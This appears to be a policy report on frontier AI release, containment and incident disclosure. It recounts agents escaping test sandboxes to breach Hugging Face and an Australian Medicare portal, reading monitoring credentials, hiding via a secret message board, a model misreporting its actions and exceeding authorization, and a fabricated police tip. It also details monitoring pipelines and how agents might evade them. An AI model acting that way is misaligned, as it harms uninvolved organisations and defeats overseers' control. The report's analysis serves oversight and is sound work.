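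*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts with a similar effect in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment. In one of their examples, the typical error in estimating an action's value is 1. If only one person is able to act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above 0. If four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone.

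Solaiman and colleagues report that while OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently reproduced it. Connor Leahy in Munich intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible, so the public got a similar model despite Leahy's decision.

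The 41 per cent figure assumes that developers err independently. But they use many of the same tests and read the same research, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they all erred together, the chance would stay at 10 per cent however many of them there were. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the curse can also work in reverse. When everyone must agree before a beneficial project can proceed, one mistaken objector can block it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that history does not clearly support conformity.

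How far the unilateralist's curse applies to AI depends on how a developer releases its model. A developer that gives 50 vetted companies access to a dangerous model still keeps it from the rest of the world and can later withdraw that access. But if even one developer publishes the weights, the restraint of all the others matters much less.

### What developers decided in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves similarly, taking full precautions only when it is far enough ahead.

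In April, however, Anthropic withheld a finished model from the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that the company had limited its most capable model to a group of technology companies under an initiative called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Members were to use the model to strengthen existing software against the kinds of attack it could carry out. Anthropic says it restricts such models because of the danger of cyberattacks and weapons. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and developed the Fable models to sell similar capability to the public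 with safeguards.

OpenAI reached a similar point on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer hosting it.

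OpenAI still released Astra after strengthening its safeguards. Its launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying users over the following days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders planned for later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the extra safety work was meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

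In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had also delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He gave the delay as an example of a company acting on its own, and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

At the end of that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, attributed the decision to problems that appeared in internal testing. Bloomberg later quoted OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its actions to users. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of how the model behaved. OpenAI did so while Anthropic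 was competing for the same customers, which shows that competitive pressure does not always lead a developer to release a model.

The gap lasted less than two months, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reported that both models meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity, that OpenAI restricts some high-risk requests, and that it plans to support approved defensive research through a separate programme. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has offered to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI.

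In August OpenAI slowed a launch merely because a critical cyber rating was possible. By November it was offering ordinary subscribers two new models with that rating. Better safeguards may fully justify the change, but most of the evidence that they are good enough comes from OpenAI, which profits from the release.

### The case for release

A flaw in a widely used program exists whether or not an AI model finds it. Defenders with the best tools can find and repair it before an attacker finds it. During one evaluation, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI began disclosing them to V8's maintainers. A company without access to such a model has to hope that someone else will check the software it depends on.

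Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument, particularly for open weights. It had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the filters on commercial models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Special access for verified defenders might solve that problem, but only for organisations that apply before they are attacked.

Outsiders also learn more when they have more access. Solaiman argues that hosted access limits outside research, while downloadable models allow more thorough study but are harder to monitor for misuse. A researcher who has the weights can repeat a developer's tests and publish the results without asking permission. By contrast, the researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed to.

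Withholding a model also concentrates power. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave some of the world's richest companies a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic may have chosen the companies sensibly, since flaws in their software would affect a great many people, but a private company still decided who could defend themselves with the best tools. The developer also keeps full use of the model, including for building the next one.

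### The case for withholding

On the day of release, attackers benefit more than defenders. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw at once, while a defender has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and get it onto every affected machine, including those whose owners rarely install updates. A period of restricted access gives defenders a head start. Project Glasswing relies on this reasoning, which holds only if its members use the time to repair software that other people also depend on.

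Safeguards on a public model reduce the danger but do not remove it. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, the model refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one in twelve prompts still got through. OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals, so fewer should succeed in real use, but a determined attacker can keep trying and needs only one to work.

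Anyone with modest skill can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. If the developer later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can do little except warn people. Releasing the weights also makes it harder to say who is responsible. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that AI companies make this point themselves, although those that sell hosted access have a commercial reason to do so.

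Withholding a model becomes less effective over time. By the end of the GPT-2 episode, OpenAI accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce what it had already described. Once a similar model is freely available, keeping one's own private mainly inconveniences honest users. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest when a model can do something dangerous that no available model can, and when defenders have a definite plan for using the extra months. The standard for releasing open weights should be higher still, because a mistake lasts as long as the model is useful to anyone.

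### Harm from a model nobody released

Danger can begin before a model reaches other people, as it did at Hugging Face, though both sides of this debate assume otherwise. A policy of withholding the main model would have made no difference in that case, because OpenAI was already withholding it.

The case for release is only slightly stronger. Outside testers might have noticed that the model tended to look for ways out of its sandbox, but developers usually invite them to examine models that are due for release, and this one wasn't. The argument about defenders is more convincing, since Hugging Face might have found the flaws in its own systems before the agents did if it had had a comparable model without filters.

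OpenAI has since acknowledged part of this problem in *Path to Astra*, which treats unauthorised action by the model as a danger during development as well as after release. It also claims, based on later tests, that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the models OpenAI was running in its own evaluation had weaker safeguards than its public products, although they had fewer users. The people at risk had no way of knowing that these models existed.

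As with release, a company that runs a dangerous test internally gains knowledge, and perhaps a faster route to its next product, while strangers bear much of the risk. If rules apply only at release, the company alone decides whether to take that risk. But a company can still withdraw a model that it has only used internally. OpenAI could lock away the model's weights within days of discovering what its agents had done, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded them.

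## When a developer must stop and contain a system

A developer's ability to stop a system protects people only if the developer uses it in time. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out ten days earlier, without knowing whose they were.

A developer that runs a dangerous system has a duty to contain it, which means stopping harmful activity and keeping it from spreading or restarting. The duty applies as soon as the system can act, so it covers training and testing as well as finished products. In practice, this requires deciding what evidence is enough to trigger a stop, who has the authority to order one, how much work has to stop, and what the developer must show before resuming it.

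### The American agencies' practices

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which offers advice on all four decisions. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian cyber defence body. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

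The ten practices in the October document are voluntary. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from five countries had already published guidance for organisations that adopt agents, advising them not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. The article is therefore not quite right to call the October document the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The October document deals instead with developers whose own agents misbehave during training or testing.

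### What evidence should trigger a stop

The agencies' central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or to keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system and need not involve hacking. An agent can also cause one by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

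The definition doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm, so there was already a control incident in late June, when OpenAI's agents took over a system and used it to get into the company's network, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, covering failures of human oversight that lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". That may be a sensible threshold for calling in a government's emergency services, but it is too high for deciding when to halt a test, because a developer that waits for signs of catastrophe will probably act too late.

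The word "uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker directed the agent to do. If an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The older rules on cybersecurity incidents should cover a hijacked agent, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The distinction hardly matters for containment, because the developer should stop the agent regardless of who instructed it.

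A trigger for stopping a system works only if someone sees the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the cyber evaluations where the incident began. Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. According to TechRadar, the company took 72 days to detect it.

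Because dangerous runs are rare, even a good monitor produces many more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a developer launches 50,000 runs, of which five are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will produce four or five real alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real. Staff who get used to dismissing false alerts will find it easy to dismiss a real one. If a second check removes 99 per cent of the false alerts and keeps the real ones, nearly half of the remaining alerts will be real.

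In outline, OpenAI now uses inexpensive classifiers to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Another model reviews everything they flag and a random 5 per cent of the rest. The most suspicious cases go to an AI investigator that reads the agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares that history with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

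### Who can order a stop

On 27 June the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Their reasons are unknown, but anyone in that position has an incentive to let a run continue. If they stop it needlessly, their colleagues lose days of work and can blame them for it, whereas probably nothing will happen if they let it continue.

A developer can correct for this by letting any responder pause a run without permission but requiring someone senior to approve the restart. The agencies similarly recommend that developers automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

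Speed is the main argument for stopping a system automatically. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In July, OpenAI's agents gained wide control of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. A manager who needed an executive's approval to stop them could easily have taken half that time to find one.

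Senior people are more useful for deciding whether to restart a system than for stopping it. Committees can't meet quickly enough to halt an attack, but they can refuse to agree that restarting is safe, and they have less stake in any one experiment than the team running it. After the July incident, OpenAI promised to brief its board's Safety and Security Committee regularly on the new controls.

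### When a contractor sets up the test

OpenAI ran the July test itself. Other developers have used outside firms to run tests, and mistakes in setting up those tests also let models reach strangers' systems.

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three organisations since April. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. In one case, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package as a result.

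It is hard to say whether these were control incidents. A model that attacks its assigned target, believing that everything around it is simulated, has arguably followed its instructions. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness created by human error. Telling a model that nothing is real also removes any reason it might have had to hold back, so the network settings become the only protection for outsiders.

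Meta blamed Irregular, an independent company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for it, for misconfiguring a test and inadvertently giving a Meta model internet access, The Indian Express reported. The model then hacked another company. Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so the explanation came only from Meta. Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular, and Google took roughly four months to confirm it, according to TechRadar.

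Both the contractor, Irregular, and the developers had a duty to contain these models. Irregular controlled the network settings and was responsible for getting them right. But the developers knew they were handing over models with hacking skills, and they could easily have checked the settings. A developer can have someone try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a run, and can watch what its model does during the run. It can delegate containment, but it should remain responsible for checking that the containment is adequate.

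Developers would have a reason to send their most dangerous tests to small firms with little money if a contractor's mistake excused the developer, but the contractor would have less reason to be careful if the developer alone were responsible. The agencies address the October practices to organisations that train or evaluate agents, which covers both companies. But their definition of a control incident refers to limits set by "the operator", and in an outsourced test that could be either company.

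Contracts should therefore state who watches the run and who must report a problem, and both sides should be able to stop the run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the May workshop found a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying others of incidents. The Indian Express explains that a victim may be able to sue several companies over one incident, leaving the companies to claim against one another, just as a shop that sells a faulty product can pursue the manufacturer.

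Because different developers use Irregular as a contractor, it may be the only party that knows which of their tests share a fault. If it finds a fault in one client's test, it should also stop any other clients' tests that have it, even if those clients would rather continue.

### How much to stop

In July OpenAI began by stopping the ExploitGym runs and then, in stages, stopped the main model and related models. It did not find and shut down one of the related models until 29 July, ten days after responders had begun ending the runs.

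Stopping one run is rarely enough when agents can leave things behind for later agents to use. Participants at the NIST workshop also said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services. The agencies advise developers to check similar agents, cancel any passwords or keys the agents obtained, and rebuild the affected systems.

A stop can also be too broad. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. A developer with good records can halt one family of models and let other work continue, but a developer with poor records should stop more because it cannot tell which models are safe.

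The pauses OpenAI announced after July were broader. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer so that OpenAI could use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", a condition with no obvious endpoint. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report on the July attack.

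In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered both training and much of the company's own use of these models.

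NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. If the later date is right, the pause lasted at most 11 days.

Anthropic decided what to stop based on the type of work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Stopping a type of work makes sense when the fault is in how a developer sets up a test, because any model could escape through the same gap. If training has taught a model the faulty behaviour, the developer needs to stop that model and related models wherever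 they are running. The July incident at OpenAI involved both kinds of fault.

### What to show before resuming

The agencies recommend that, before restarting, a developer rebuild its systems from copies it has verified and repair or report any flaw the agents used. It should also check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, and record its decision and the risk it has accepted.

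OpenAI would have failed this test when it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. It had blocked the known route the day before, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

For systems that learn, the agencies also recommend that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it reaching outside its sandbox, the model may learn to stay inside or it may learn to avoid the monitor, and for a while the developer will not be able to tell which.

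OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet for its October restart. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the result an "offline world". The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out, which is a much more demanding check than repairing the last known flaw. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

OpenAI still judged the results itself. METR and Redwood Research, which had also reviewed the July incident, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified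 the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

The agencies suggest replaying an incident to see whether new controls would have caught it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes expanded monitoring that the company tested this way, using the recorded behaviour of the July agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that in this test the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

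The 30-hour interval is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August chronology, in which agents were back on the internet about three days before the break-in. OpenAI may have measured from a later escape. Either way, 30 hours would have been long enough to stop the test.

The replay shows that the new system can recognise this attack, but it provides little evidence about how the system would handle attacks that OpenAI has not already studied. A replay alone also does not measure the rate of false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every run would pass.

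The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitors. Live agents might notice them and change their behaviour or try to disable them. This is a realistic worry because the July agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received the June alert let the run continue.

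The September incident is better evidence because it was a live case. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This time the company stopped the run. But this is only one case, and OpenAI cannot count the escapes its monitors have missed.

### The cost of stopping too early or too late

Halting a run slows research and leaves expensive computers idle while competitors carry on. OpenAI conceded in July that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Stopping can also hinder safety research, because developers learn how dangerous a model is partly by running the kinds of test that went wrong in 2026. A developer that halted its evaluations but continued training would understand its model less and less as the model became more capable.

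Some of this work also benefits outsiders. While testing its new defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Criminals might otherwise have found the flaw first. Brotli's maintainers have since released repaired versions.

When a developer stops a system too late, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. By TechRadar's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half of these cases reached an outside party. The organisations affected included Services Australia, whose Medicare portal serves the public. Nobody had asked these organisations whether they wanted to take part in a test. Future benefits to the public do not replace consent, just as a drug company may not test a new medicine on people without asking them, even if it might one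 day cure them.

A developer's calculation about whether to pause a system is biased in the same way as its decision to release one. Suppose a warning indicates a 2 per cent chance of $200 million of harm, and a pause long enough to investigate properly costs $1 million. The expected harm is $4 million, so the developer should pause. But if it would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $400,000, and it expects to save money by carrying on.

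The same arithmetic is a reason not to pause for long over a weak warning. If the chance of harm were one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $200,000, less than the cost of a fortnight's pause. A developer can instead freeze one run for ten minutes while someone looks at it, which costs very little, and widen the stop if the evidence gets worse. On 27 June even a short freeze would have given the staff time to ask why agents in an isolated test were scanning the company's network.

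Testing offline makes the choice easier, since a test that cannot reach strangers cannot hurt them if it goes wrong. It also makes the test less realistic, and models that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better when tested. Some tests will therefore still need live systems. Security firms already handle this by getting a company's written permission before they try to break into its network.

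## Who must be told, how soon and how much

When containment fails, the developer may be the only one that knows what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody in the Australian government noticed. The government found out from an email OpenAI sent to one of its agencies in September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light without that email.

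### Five audiences

Victims of an intrusion need to know first, because they can limit the damage by changing passwords, blocking the agent's way in and checking what it altered. To start, they only need to know when the intrusion happened, what route the agent took and which accounts it used, if any. An explanation of why the agent did it can wait. Evidence may also be lost if they are told late, since many organisations delete their logs after a few months.

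The maker of a flawed product needs full technical detail in private so that it can reproduce and repair the flaw before criminals learn of it. Until the maker repairs the flaw, all its other customers are exposed too.

Regulators also need early notice, but usually in less detail. If three developers each report an escape through the same program, a regulator can see the pattern and warn the program's other users. The regulator may also have the power to demand answers that a victim cannot get.

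Other developers need to know how the agent escaped and what in its training or testing may have encouraged the escape, because their own models may do the same. They rarely need the victim's name. In July, any developer that, like OpenAI, relied on Artifactory to keep its agents off the internet could have had the same flaw in its sandbox.

The public can wait longest but needs the fullest account, since voters and customers have to judge whether a company is fit to run such tests. A developer has good reason to hold back details of an attack until the victim is safe. The danger is that the developer also decides when its own investigation is finished, and so how long the public waits.

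### The model from computer security

Security researchers long ago settled a similar problem with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Publishing at once would help attackers, while saying nothing would leave users exposed and take the pressure off the maker. A deadline keeps the maker from stalling. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

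OpenAI has followed a version of this practice since before the 2026 incidents. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI's staff or AI tools find in other people's software, including software the company uses internally. OpenAI prefers to write to the maker's security address, go through a national response centre or file a private report, and by default it avoids public bug trackers.

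Vulnerability reporting is a poor fit for an intrusion by the developer's own agent. The person who reports a flaw is ordinarily an outsider doing the software's maker a favour, but a developer whose agent has already used the flaw owes the affected system's owner an account of the damage as well as a report of the flaw. The practice also deals with software rather than model behaviour. OpenAI's policy on reporting flaws in its own products, for example, excludes model behaviour and directs such reports to other channels.

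### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to work on questions about Australian medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament in November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States.

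The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The portal held no individual medical or financial records. The non-public material the agent viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

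After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs, and by 12 August it had documented the breach. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw it the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, and took the portal offline that evening.

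By then, the flaw had remained open for 88 days after the agent found it, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 34 of those days. Anyone else could have used it in that time, which is the strongest objection to the delay even if the agent did no lasting damage. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", but the agency could have shut the portal in August if OpenAI had sent it a two-sentence warning.

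The government was responsible for some of the delay. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office first hearing of the breach, though OpenAI would probably have shortened that gap by telephoning a senior official instead of writing to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained about how late the notice came and how it was given. He added that the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

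The documents also show a victim trying to control what the public heard. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. A victim can fairly ask for a few days to finish its repairs, but it should not have a veto over disclosure, because a victim with weak defences may want silence for the same reasons as the developer.

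Kwon opened his appearance before the parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October with an apology, and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the victims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company had not gone straight to ministers because its staff saw the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. In effect, they had followed the habits of vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, which suggests that the month's delay in August and September was a choice rather than a technical necessity. OpenAI has since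 added real-time monitoring, which makes such speed easier.

The number of other victims OpenAI has told is uncertain. Information Age reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but does not name its source or any of the organisations. The figure is plausible given the size of the review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. Some of the notices may concern failed attempts or minor misuse, so the figure is not a reliable count of breaches. TechRadar counted only about 30 disclosed cases from four developers between July and October, so if the figure of 100 is roughly right, many victims have been told privately about incidents that are not public.

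### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". They apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. It therefore does not cover a contractor that tests models but does not train them, even if the contractor caused the escape.

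Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

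A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states use the same definition.

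The states differ more on timing. California's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. A company that investigates slowly can argue that it has not yet discovered anything. New York mostly prevents this by starting its 72 hours as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed. The Code adds deadlines in days and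 explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Intrusion by an unreleased model, nobody injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Covered only if the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
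| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | As in California, but only from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably not covered if the model was never on the market |
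| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | EU AI Office | The 5-day deadline suits the event, but the model's status is a problem here too |

Little of this applies to the Hugging Face intrusion. The American laws cover unreleased models, since a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. But nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception could have triggered California's duty. The agents evaded automated security checks and used a hidden message board, but OpenAI could reply that they were hiding from software, not deceiving the company, or that their conduct did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side, which is a flaw in a rule that people must apply within days.

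Europe's rules, by contrast, can cover a breach in which nobody is hurt, but The Next Web points out that they apply only once a model is on the market, and the main model in the July attack never was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which drove about one in twenty of the attacking agents, was a public product, so OpenAI may have owed the AI Office a report about that model's smaller part. It would be odd if, when two models worked together on a break-in, a company had to report only the part played by the one it had put on sale.

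The Medicare breach would probably have triggered none of these duties. It caused no injury or great damage, no deception of OpenAI was reported, and the model was again internal.

These four rules also do not require the developer to tell the victim, unless the victim is the authority that receives the report. Data protection laws generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, but that organisation may not know that an intruder got in. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. Victims cannot sue under the New York law, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

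Both state laws may also be short-lived. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider them prime targets for a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI wrote its own disclosure rules after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company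 had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the episode did not clearly fall under the EU code's categories either.

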